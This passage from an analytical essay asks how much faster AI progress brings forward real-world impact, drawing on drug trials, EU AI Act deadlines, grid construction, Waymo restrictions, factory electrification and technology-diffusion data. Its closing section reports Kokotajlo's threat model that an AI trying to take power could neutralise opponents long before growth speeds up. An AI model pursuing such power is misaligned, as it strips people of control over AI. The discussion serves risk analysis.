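The slow growth that Naam found is harder to explain away. ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so errors in METR's trend are unlikely to be the cause. Staff may have given AI harder work as it improved. OpenAI does say that its agents are handling increasingly complex tasks, but also that they succeed more often. Cotra had described this problem to Narayanan when discussing a proposal to track the share of live software issues that AI solves. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people use it for every issue of that type, and the issues left over are the ones it can't solve.

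If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be about five doublings behind the benchmarks, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the horizon on real work instead doubles only every eight months, the delay grows by four months each time the length of the task doubles. This lag also rises with difficulty, but it could leave pass-through at 1 if laboratory progress speeds up both horizons. If the surprising progress has sped up only the benchmark horizon, real work gains nothing from it. Checking whether internal horizons grow faster when benchmark horizons do would help distinguish these cases, but the OpenAI figures that Naam used cover only about four months.

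## Do law and construction keep their own calendar?

Even AI that does its job well may have to wait for a clinical trial, a permit or a power line. Whether the wait cancels the effect of faster AI progress depends on what starts and ends the wait.

A delay with a set duration, such as a clinical trial, starts when the capability arrives. If the capability arrives a year earlier, the delay also ends a year earlier, so pass-through is 1. A delay that lasts until a set date, such as the opening of a substation, doesn't end sooner when AI progress is faster, so it can reduce pass-through to 0. A delay caused by people's response to AI depends on how they react to its arrival. Their response might cancel part of the time gained, or make transformative AI arrive later than it would have without the faster progress.

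Real delays can be hard to classify as durations or dates. A legal deadline can favour products that arrive early, and a queue can make a duration more like a date.

### Trials and reviews

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within roughly two to four years of diagnosis. Researchers used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company asks for approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well.

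In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that 320 patients in the trial would take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company also said that AI lets it choose a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. By its figures, AI saves one to three years in the laboratory. AI doesn't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, but the trial can still finish earlier because it can start earlier.

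Even a trial of fixed length can start late, because it needs doctors, hospitals and patients with the right disease. Insilico alone has chosen 31 candidate drugs, and 13 have permission to enter human trials. Suppose that in some field hospitals can start 12 trials a year and laboratories produce 10 candidates a year. The sixtieth candidate arrives in year 6 and goes straight into a trial. If AI raises output to 15 a year, the sixtieth arrives in year 4 but has to wait until year 5 for a place, so half of the two-year gain is lost. If hospitals could start only 10 trials a year, the whole gain would be lost. Hospitals would presumably test the most promising drugs first, so a very good drug might not have to wait at all.

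Better drugs could make trials somewhat quicker. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a trial of a drug that worked twice as well would need about a quarter as many, or 80 instead of 320, and doctors could recruit them sooner. But each patient would still take the drug for 52 weeks, and regulators would probably want more than 80 to look for rare side effects.

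Reviews of AI medical devices also start when the maker has something to submit, but AI keeps improving during the review. If a review takes nine months and a better version comes out every six, a maker that started again with each new version would never finish, so it has to submit one version and keep it unchanged. Doctors then use a version that is at least nine months old. When progress is fast, that version is further behind the latest one, but doctors still get it earlier than they would have if progress had been slow.

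### Europe's moving deadline

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The main start date for these duties was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, and postponed the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

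Unlike the substation's opening date, these dates don't stop anyone from selling AI beforehand. A company that puts its product on the market before the duties apply can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

Suppose a company needs a year to meet the requirements for a new hiring tool. If it finishes the tool in June 2028, it can start selling in June 2029. If it finishes in June 2027 instead, it can start selling at once. Finishing one year earlier gets the tool to customers two years earlier, so pass-through is 2.

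Fast progress makes this exemption less valuable, though. A company that wants to put a much better model into its hiring tool in 2029 must either meet the full requirements or keep selling the old design.

Some buyers may wait anyway. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows certain official technical standards, and these are late. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A hospital that refuses to buy until the standards exist would not buy any sooner if better AI arrived a year earlier.

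Lawmakers cited missing standards and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities as reasons for the postponement, and neither had anything to do with how quickly AI was improving. In this respect the law does follow its own schedule, and it fell behind that schedule. But the same amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban because such systems had come into wide use, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. If those systems had arrived earlier, lawmakers might well have banned them sooner.

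Critics doubt the extra time will make compliance easier. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time for itself. If she is right, missing the new deadlines will delay a product about as long as missing the old ones would have. Companies making AI for regulated products will be able to test it in real conditions before it complies, which should help a little because part of the work can start as soon as they have a prototype.

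### Building for the AI that people expect

Planners usually choose completion dates for power lines and substations based on a forecast. How much it helps for an AI capability to arrive early therefore depends on when the builders learn it is coming.

Suppose that in the worked example, large-scale use of AI needs a new grid connection that takes five years to build. Everyone expects the capability in year 10, so the utility plans to start building in year 5. But the capability arrives after 6.7 years.

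| When the utility learns of the faster pace | Construction starts | Power available | Years gained | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 1.7 | Year 6.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Year 5 or later | Year 5 | Year 10 | 0 | 0 |

Underpredicting AI progress can therefore lower pass-through, because people build for the AI they expect. If forecasters correct their mistake in time, the grid can be ready when the capability arrives early, but if they find out only when the model appears, the grid connection opens no sooner than it would have otherwise.

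Knowing that AI is progressing faster may not be enough to bring construction forward. Building early is risky, so someone must also be confident enough to pay for it. Amodei, for example, refused to order computing power for the most optimistic date. A utility that built for year 6.7 and then had to wait until year 10 for customers would have spent a great deal of money on idle equipment.

Companies that want a grid connection also have to queue for it. A company that applied years ago may already have a connection date, but one that applies only when the AI arrives starts its wait then. If that wait had a fixed length, AI that arrived a year sooner would get the company connected a year sooner. But fast progress makes many companies apply at once, and if the utility can't hire more engineers, they all wait longer.

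Even with a shortage of new connections, existing data centres could run a new model for some customers. The shortage would matter most for effects that need an enormous amount of computing, which probably include transforming the economy.

### When people push back

Leicht's argument that faster AI meets more friction says nothing about how much more. A small surprise might pass almost unnoticed while a large one provoked a crackdown. One way to represent this is to let the extra delay grow with the square of the head start, g, measured in years:

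years gained = g − 0.2 × g²

The 0.2 is invented, and a calmer society would have a lower number.

| Head start | Extra delay | Years gained | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 6 years | 7.2 years | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The gain is largest, at 1.25 years, when the head start is two and a half years. Beyond that point, faster progress delays the impact. A head start of 3.3 years still yields a gain of 1.1 years, a third of the head start, but another year of head start would cut the gain to 0.6 years. So pass-through can be positive overall even when a further speed-up would delay the impact.

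A response lowers pass-through only if it is harsher because the AI came early. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. If officials would have held back models that powerful for 19 days whenever they appeared, the hold didn't reduce the head start, because the same short delay would have applied later. If they acted only because the models came before the government had a procedure for them, the hold shortened the head start by 19 days, or about 5% of a one-year head start. A longer hold on a more powerful model could shorten it much more.

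Opposition to data centres is more likely to depend on how fast they are built. American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures they decided on 3 November 2026, as Political Wire (2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Ten data centres built in two years would probably push up local bills more than the same ten built over a decade, because the power supply would have less time to expand.

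These votes may delay AI less than they appear to. They were local, so a developer could look for a site in the next county, though that works less well if the next county votes the same way. Some of the lost computing power would have been used to develop new models, so part of the harm would be a later capability date rather than lower pass-through.

California restricted Waymo's driverless cars in response to faults. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or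 injuries.

Waymo suspended freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and also outside California in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway trips in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

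The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). If software that can handle roadworks arrives a year sooner, the cars can return a year sooner, so faster progress on this software should shorten the delay. But launching earlier with the same software wouldn't have achieved much. Suppose the cars will be able to handle roadworks in 2028. Starting freeway trips a year earlier would give passengers an extra year of interrupted service, but lasting service would still begin in 2028 unless the extra driving helped engineers find the fault sooner, which it might, since this fault showed up on real roads.

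Narayanan and Kapoor think driverless cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of road trials. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, driverless cars have taken this long because today's AI needs far more examples than people do, and future AI may not.

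Both explanations can be true, because the total delay is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Suppose regulators require a year of trials in each round. An AI that needs eight rounds takes eight years, and one that learns twice as much from each round takes four under the same rules. In that case pass-through would be above 1, provided the surprising progress in AI includes learning from fewer examples.

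### The dispute over high-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems use statistical methods that are decades old and consider only a few hand-picked facts. They found none that used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation.

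They also describe a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sepsis tool shows that testing matters, but hospitals were already using it when its failures were discovered, so it is an odd example of slow adoption. Institutions may also have kept simple formulas for risk scoring because complicated ones predict people's behaviour only slightly better. If so, they had little reason to switch, and we can't infer from the delay how long they would take to accept something much better.

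The AI Futures Project answers that these examples are outdated. In the 2010s, a hospital had to buy AI, connect it to its systems and train its staff, but doctors can now use a chatbot without asking anyone. The Project cites a study, which it already calls obsolete, in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One member of the team is a doctor who, like a growing number of his colleagues, types treatment plans into a chatbot and asks whether he has missed anything. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project concludes that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious ones.

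Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that includes doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking for a second opinion is sensible, because even an unreliable AI can help catch mistakes. They don't expect doctors to hand their decisions over to AI, given malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation.

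The figures of 76% and 12% come from different surveys and measure different uses. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a drug's side effects has used it for a clinical decision, but not for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The growth of one percentage point is harder for the AI Futures Project to explain, because models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2024. Both surveys are too old to show how much doctors rely on AI now, but they can still provide some evidence about how its use spreads.

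Doctors ask chatbots for advice without waiting for their hospitals, so if a better chatbot arrives a year earlier, they get better advice about a year earlier. But this saves little labour, because the doctor still examines the patient and makes the decision. Transforming medicine would require AI to do much of that work itself, and then the rules on devices and liability would apply. Here Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case for delay. Pass-through could still be high, because legislators might not start changing those rules until the AI exists, and earlier AI would then start that process earlier.

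Patients could avoid some of this delay by skipping the doctor, which the AI Futures Project notes people on Reddit already advise each other to do. This works for advice, but patients still can't prescribe themselves antibiotics or order their own scans. The delay would then apply mainly to care that the law reserves for professionals.

### Which delay matters where

The table gives the most likely effect of a capability arriving a year early. These are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has measured pass-through in any of these fields.

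| Field | Main external delay | How much of the year survives | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Trials and approval, which are durations | Most of it | A shortage of patients or trial sites |
| Informal medical advice | Hardly any | Nearly all | Rules against chatbots giving advice |
| AI that makes treatment decisions | Device review and liability law | Unknown | Whether legislators act before or after the AI exists |
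| Driverless cars | Safety conditions and staged road trials | Most of it, if the early capability includes safe driving on real roads | A serious accident |
| Uses that need new data centres | Construction dates and grid queues | Little if the progress is a surprise, more if builders expected it | Local opposition |
| Most office work | Few legal barriers | Depends on the firms | New rules on automation |

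Many uses face more than one of these delays. If an AI-designed drug needs a factory that will open in 2033, finishing its trials in 2032 instead of 2033 doesn't get it to patients any sooner. But if the company waited for good trial results before building the factory, finishing the trials a year earlier would let construction start a year earlier, and patients would get the drug a year sooner.

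Law is especially hard to assess. Lawyers use AI freely for research and drafting, so they can start using a better model with little delay. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in legal services can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit file three times as many pages and the judge reads no faster, the case takes longer. Courts could reduce the delay by letting AI do some of the reading, but a judge may have good reasons to refuse.

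## How long do organisations take to change?

Most office work faces few legal barriers, so AI's effect on it depends mainly on how long firms take to reorganise. They may have to change procedures, retrain staff, tidy up their data and even replace buildings before they benefit from a new technology. The best-known example is the electric motor. American factories began using it in the 1880s, but it did little for their productivity until the 1920s.

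### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and the belts between floors ran through holes that let fire spread.

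Factory owners first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else, including the shafts that carried power to the machines. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had its motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change was sensible because it let the mill use power from a dam upriver. But the shafts still wasted energy and determined where the machines stood.

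Owners then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later they gave every machine its own motor. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that they could not have done this with steam because small steam engines were far too inefficient.

Most of the benefit came from the new factory designs that were possible once the shafts were gone. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe lighter, single-storey factories with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and a firm could alter one section without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster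 than the labour and capital it used. In the following decade it grew more than 5% a year faster, and 13 of the 14 main groups of industries sped up.

Paul David, the economic historian who made this story famous, explained the delay in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories still worked, so scrapping them was rarely profitable. The best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners added motors to the old shafting and kept the idle steam engines, so they had more equipment to pay for without producing much more. Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and they had to learn from one project after another. Employers had little reason to pay for this learning, because competitors could copy the results or hire the staff. Electricity also didn't become much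 cheaper until after 1914–17.

David found that the spread of motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity. David and Wright also credit the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage was 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

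Most of this evidence compares industries, because the original census returns from individual factories no longer exist. Such comparisons can't rule out that booming demand led some industries both to buy more motors and to become more productive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) fills part of the gap in factory-level data with state records on factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926.

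### Would an earlier motor have brought an earlier boom?

If engineers had worked out the modern electric factory ten years sooner, an owner whose building was due for replacement in 1920 would still have waited until 1920. That doesn't necessarily mean the ten years would have been lost.

But buildings don't all wear out together. If factories last 40 years and owners replace a fortieth of them each year, half are electric 20 years after the design becomes available. If the design comes ten years sooner, so does the halfway point, because everyone who rebuilds in those ten years can choose electricity instead of steam. Pass-through for the whole economy is therefore 1, even though each building has a fixed replacement date.

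Pass-through would be much lower if most owners rebuilt in a single burst, and the 1920s looked partly like that. Cheap power, high wages and good conditions for investment arrived at about the same time, and one of the causes, the end of immigration, had nothing to do with motors. If the design had come earlier, owners might still have waited until the 1920s to rebuild. But power became cheap partly because engineers built larger and more efficient generating stations, and faster electrical progress could have brought those forward. The history is therefore compatible with anything from a low pass-through to a high one.

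David warned that computers might face more inertia than motors. A firm's data and procedures don't wear out as factory buildings do, so an insurer can keep handling claims the same way indefinitely. New insurers could still build their business around AI from the start, much as the growing tobacco firms built electric factories. If AI arrived a year earlier, these new insurers would get a year's head start over the old firms.

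### Why productivity can fall first

Reorganising costs money before it brings any benefit. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each handle one unit of work a year. It assigns ten of them to spend two years rebuilding its records for AI. Output falls to 90 units a year while the wage bill stays the same, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. In the third year the ten return to their normal work, and the staff handle 115 units with AI's help.

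The dip is partly an accounting error. Accountants would have counted a new building as an investment, but they usually treat rebuilt records and retrained staff as ordinary costs. The figures for those two years therefore left out something valuable that the insurer was producing. Later the error reverses, because the firm benefits from an asset that doesn't appear in its accounts. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* makes the similar point that learning and investment can make an innovation seem to hurt productivity at first.

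In this example, if three insurers are in the dip for every two that have come out of it, average productivity is the same as before AI. National productivity figures can therefore stay flat while firms change a great deal. If AI arrives a year early and firms start reorganising at once, the dip also comes a year early, so faster progress would initially make the figures look worse.

The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a firm that is wasting its money on AI has the same initial dip. Only the later rise distinguishes the two cases, so anyone who explains a dip by the J-curve should say in advance when they expect the rise.

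Factory electrification partly fits the expected pattern. In figures that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. But factories bought many other things in those forty years, so we can't attribute the whole fall to electric motors.

### Newer technologies have spread faster

Forty years was about normal for the period. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied how 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%. Newer technologies spread faster, and this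 trend began long before computers.

These lags are estimates, because records often don't show exactly when a technology arrived. Use typically grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so Comin and Hobijn could infer from the bend in each country's curve when use began there.

Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once it arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated the date a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, technologies took an average of 42 years to arrive. Poor countries have been catching up on arrival but falling further behind on intensity, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri calculated that this gap in intensity accounts for the widening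 income gap between countries in the twentieth century.

Latham-Proença notes that a permanent shortfall in how intensively firms use AI limits its eventual effect, which can't be represented exactly as a delay. If firms only ever use AI for half of what it can do, and transforming the economy takes more than half, then getting the AI a year earlier won't bring about that transformation.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the estimates to mobile networks and green technologies.

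| Technology | When the clock starts | Average lag before countries adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973, when General Motors built a prototype | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, when the first commercial service opened in Norway | 2 years |

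The table exaggerates how much faster digital technologies are. It measures 4G from when a company was already selling it, but solar power from a laboratory cell that was decades away from competing with coal. The 4G data also count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The estimates are rough too. Fink and colleagues rejected a result as implausible only if a country seemed to have adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, which is a wide margin when the average lag is two years.

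Still, the trend across the whole sample is too large to dismiss. The lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented.

### What a shrinking lag says about early arrival

Adoption lags have been shrinking, so it is reasonable to expect AI to spread quickly. Whether it would spread even faster if it arrived earlier depends on why the lags have been shrinking.

Newer technologies may be easier to adopt. A phone app, for example, doesn't need new infrastructure such as a railway. In that case the lag depends on the technology, not on when it arrives, so pass-through is 1.

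Alternatively, the world may have become better at adopting new technologies as people got richer and better educated and built roads and phone networks. AI that came early would then reach a world slightly less ready for it. In the worked example, arriving 3.3 years early would add about four months to the eight-year lag.

Faster technical progress could also shorten lags by itself. Comin and Hobijn's model assumes that a technology gets cheaper to adopt as the best available technology pulls further ahead of it. The lag is then the time the best technology takes to improve by a fixed proportion, so progress that is 50% faster cuts the lag by a third. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier model of waiting for costs to fall, and it is also an assumption.

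| Why lags have been shrinking | Lag if AI comes 3.3 years early | Years gained | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer technologies are easier to adopt | 8 years | 3.3 | 1 |
| The world gets better at adopting, by 1.1% a year | 8.3 years | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| The world gets better at adopting, by 5.7% a year | 9.7 years | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Faster progress makes adoption cheaper | 5.3 years | 6 | 1.8 |

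The 5.7% is Fink and colleagues' estimate for technologies invented since 1990. It depends entirely on three generations of mobile network, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. All four rows are consistent with a lag that has shrunk for two centuries, so that trend doesn't help us choose between them. Comin and Mestieri's model doesn't help either, because each lag is an input to it.

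Some countries' histories seem to fit a readiness date better, with the country adopting technologies once it is ready for them. Comin and Hobijn found that the rise of Japan, and later of the East Asian "Tigers" such as South Korea, coincided with a large fall in their adoption lags relative to industrialised countries. A country that started to industrialise in 1870 and took up all existing inventions at once would have a lag of 45 years for an invention from 1825 and 35 years for one from 1835. If the older invention had appeared a year sooner, its lag would have been 46 years, and the country would still have adopted it in 1870. This applies less well to countries that were already industrial, which could adopt inventions as they appeared.

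### Access, use and intensity

Access to AI usually spreads quickly, because a company can offer a new model over the internet in many countries on the same day, but use already varies more between countries. An International Monetary Fund analysis of data from Windows computers, cited by Latham-Proença, found that people in poorer countries lag substantially in using language models.

How intensively firms use AI matters most for transforming the economy, and headline adoption rates can badly overstate it. Suppose half of all firms use AI, a fifth of the employees in those firms use it, and they use it for a tenth of their working hours. If the firms are of similar size, AI plays a part in 1% of all working hours. If it halves the time those tasks take, it saves 0.5% of the economy's labour. The adoption rate would be 50%, but the effect could still be too small to notice. If every remaining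 firm adopted AI in the same way, the saving would rise only to 1%. If the original users instead used it all day, with the same benefit, it would rise to 5%.

The medical surveys discussed earlier show the same difference, because most of the doctors who used AI did not use it for diagnosis.

Knowing whether stronger models have become productive faster than weaker ones would help show whether better AI shortens the deployment lag. METR's recent pilot is encouraging, because people with the newer of two models got more done within eight hours of work. The upgrade needed no reorganisation, much as a mill could replace its steam engine without moving its looms.

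New ways of using AI can take much longer to catch on. ChatGPT's users largely ignored its "thinking" models until the software began choosing a model for them, so the delay in that case depended more on a design decision than on how capable the models were.

Even good data on successive models would not show whether faster results came from stronger models or from firms having had more practice with AI by the time later models arrived. A better test would give similar firms the same model at different times. Suppose one group of insurers gets it in January and another gets it the following January. If each group takes three years to reorganise, the first finishes a year sooner and pass-through is 1. If both finish in the same month because they were waiting for the same new accounting system, pass-through is 0.

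### When AI does some of the rebuilding

AI has already made rewriting software much faster. One engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

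These cases weaken one of David's reasons for delay. Owners kept old steam engines because they still worked and cost too much to replace, and firms keep old software for the same reasons. If replacing old software becomes cheap, firms have less reason to keep it.

But both projects were unusually well suited to AI. Engineers could check the new program against the old one, which already did what the new one had to do. Users didn't have to learn a new job, and nobody had to negotiate with a regulator or collect missing records. The rewrites resemble the Taftville mill, which got a new source of power but kept its looms. An insurer that rebuilds its claims system around AI also has to settle who makes each decision and who is responsible when it is wrong.

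Suppose rebuilding software takes 18 months of the eight-year lag in the worked example, and nothing else can happen in the meantime. Cutting the rebuild to three and a half months would shorten the lag to 6.8 years. If the firm also had to spend those same 18 months retraining its staff, faster programming would save no time.

A shorter lag also doesn't raise pass-through by itself. These rewriting tools exist now, so they will be available whether the capability in the example takes 6.7 years to arrive or ten. The lag is 6.8 years in both cases, so the economy still gains 3.3 years. Pass-through rises above 1 only if faster progress also gives firms better rebuilding tools than they would otherwise have had at that stage of the work.

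### Do frequent releases slow firms down?

Fast progress could lengthen the lag if firms keep putting off reorganisation until the next model. Waiting makes sense while the cost of reorganising falls by more each year than the firm would save by starting now. Call that cost C, the yearly saving B, and the rate at which the cost falls d. If we ignore interest, the best time to wait is:

wait in years = ln(d × C / B) / d

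If the result is negative, the firm should start immediately. The table shows what happens when the cost of reorganising starts falling 50% faster, if that cost is initially ten times the annual saving.

| Rate at which the cost falls | Best wait | Rate when progress is 50% faster | Best wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | None | 15% a year | 32 months | 32 months longer |
| 20% a year | 42 months | 30% a year | 44 months | 2 months longer |
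| 30% a year | 44 months | 45% a year | 40 months | 4 months shorter |

Faster progress gives firms more reason to wait, but it also brings a good enough price sooner. In the first row, which is the sceptic's best case, firms that would have started at once now wait 32 months. That uses up most of a 3.3-year head start and leaves a pass-through of about 0.2. In the other rows the two effects nearly cancel. The calculation assumes that a waiting firm loses only the yearly saving. If starting early teaches it something useful, or a competitor is taking its customers, it should wait less.

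A firm that doesn't wait may have to redo some of its work. Suppose a reorganisation takes two years, a new model comes out every six months, and each release makes a tenth of the finished work obsolete. The reorganisation then takes about two and a half years. If releases come every three months and each still makes a tenth obsolete, it takes about four years. But if these more frequent releases are smaller and each makes only a twentieth obsolete, it takes about two and a half years. The number of releases therefore matters less than how much finished work becomes obsolete each year.

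Electrification offers some support for the worry that starting early with a halfway solution could delay a better one. A factory owner who had just bought motors to drive groups of machines would have had to scrap a fairly new system to give each machine its own motor. David and Wright note that mixing old and new equipment often limited what factories could do with electricity.

Firms using AI can often avoid the problem by finishing the job with an older model, as long as its maker still offers it, and switching only when the improvement is worth the disruption. Much of the preparation will also suit later models. An insurer that spends a year correcting its customers' addresses and scanning its paper files won't have to do that again when the next model comes out.

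## Whose use of AI has to change?

The length of the deployment lag depends on whose use of AI we are waiting for. An insurer that takes ten years to reorganise around AI doesn't delay an army or an AI company that starts using the same system next month.

In a 2025 exchange with Narayanan, Cotra said she thought they had been asking different questions. She took Narayanan to be asking when AI would have replaced every last job, which depends on the most conservative adopters in medicine, law and other heavily regulated fields. She was asking where AI would first have explosive consequences, which depends on the fastest adopters. She was thinking particularly of illegitimate and harmful uses, because regulation and people's preferences restrain them less than helpful ones.

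### The first adopter and the last

Every user of AI has its own impact date, so Cotra's two questions pick out opposite ends of the same list:

first world-changing effect = the earliest impact date among users able to cause it

full automation = the latest impact date among all users

The table adds four users to the worked example, with made-up waiting times. The last hospital can't hand its work to AI until the law changes in year 30.

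| User | Wait after the capability arrives | Impact at forecast pace | Impact at true pace | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 6 months | Year 10.5 | Year 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Army | 3 years | Year 13 | Year 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Typical firm | 8 years | Year 18 | Year 14.7 | 3.3 |
| Last hospital | Until year 30 | Year 30 | Year 30 | 0 |

If even one hospital has a fixed date for adopting AI, faster AI progress won't make full automation arrive any sooner. It will still bring forward the first world-changing effect, unless every user able to cause that effect also has a fixed date. Transforming the economy falls between the two, since it requires most firms in most large industries to adopt AI, but not every hospital.

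The first adopter matters only if it can change the world by itself. An accountant who starts using AI five years before her competitors gets richer but changes little else. The AI Futures Project named AI companies, governments and armed forces as groups whose early use would matter more. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. For these groups, that argument doesn't depend on how doctors use chatbots.

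Its evidence about governments and armed forces is thin. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, but that includes people who use it to tidy up emails. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than the Project had expected, but a contract doesn't show that soldiers rely on the product. White House staff are suspected of using a chatbot to set tariffs, which would be a better example if true. Popular models gave much the same odd formula when people asked them, but the government denies that staff used one. If they did, one staff member could have affected world trade in a single session, and measures of how widely people use AI would have missed it.

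### Growth as a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, had argued earlier that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes important. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but through different abilities, each with its own lag, so he saw no reason to expect them at the same time. An AI trying to take power would only have to neutralise its opponents, which might be much quicker than spreading a technology through the world economy.

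Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Anyone who waited for growth to speed up would have noticed Europe's rise 150 years late. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy and accepted that the point of no return might come after growth speeds up.

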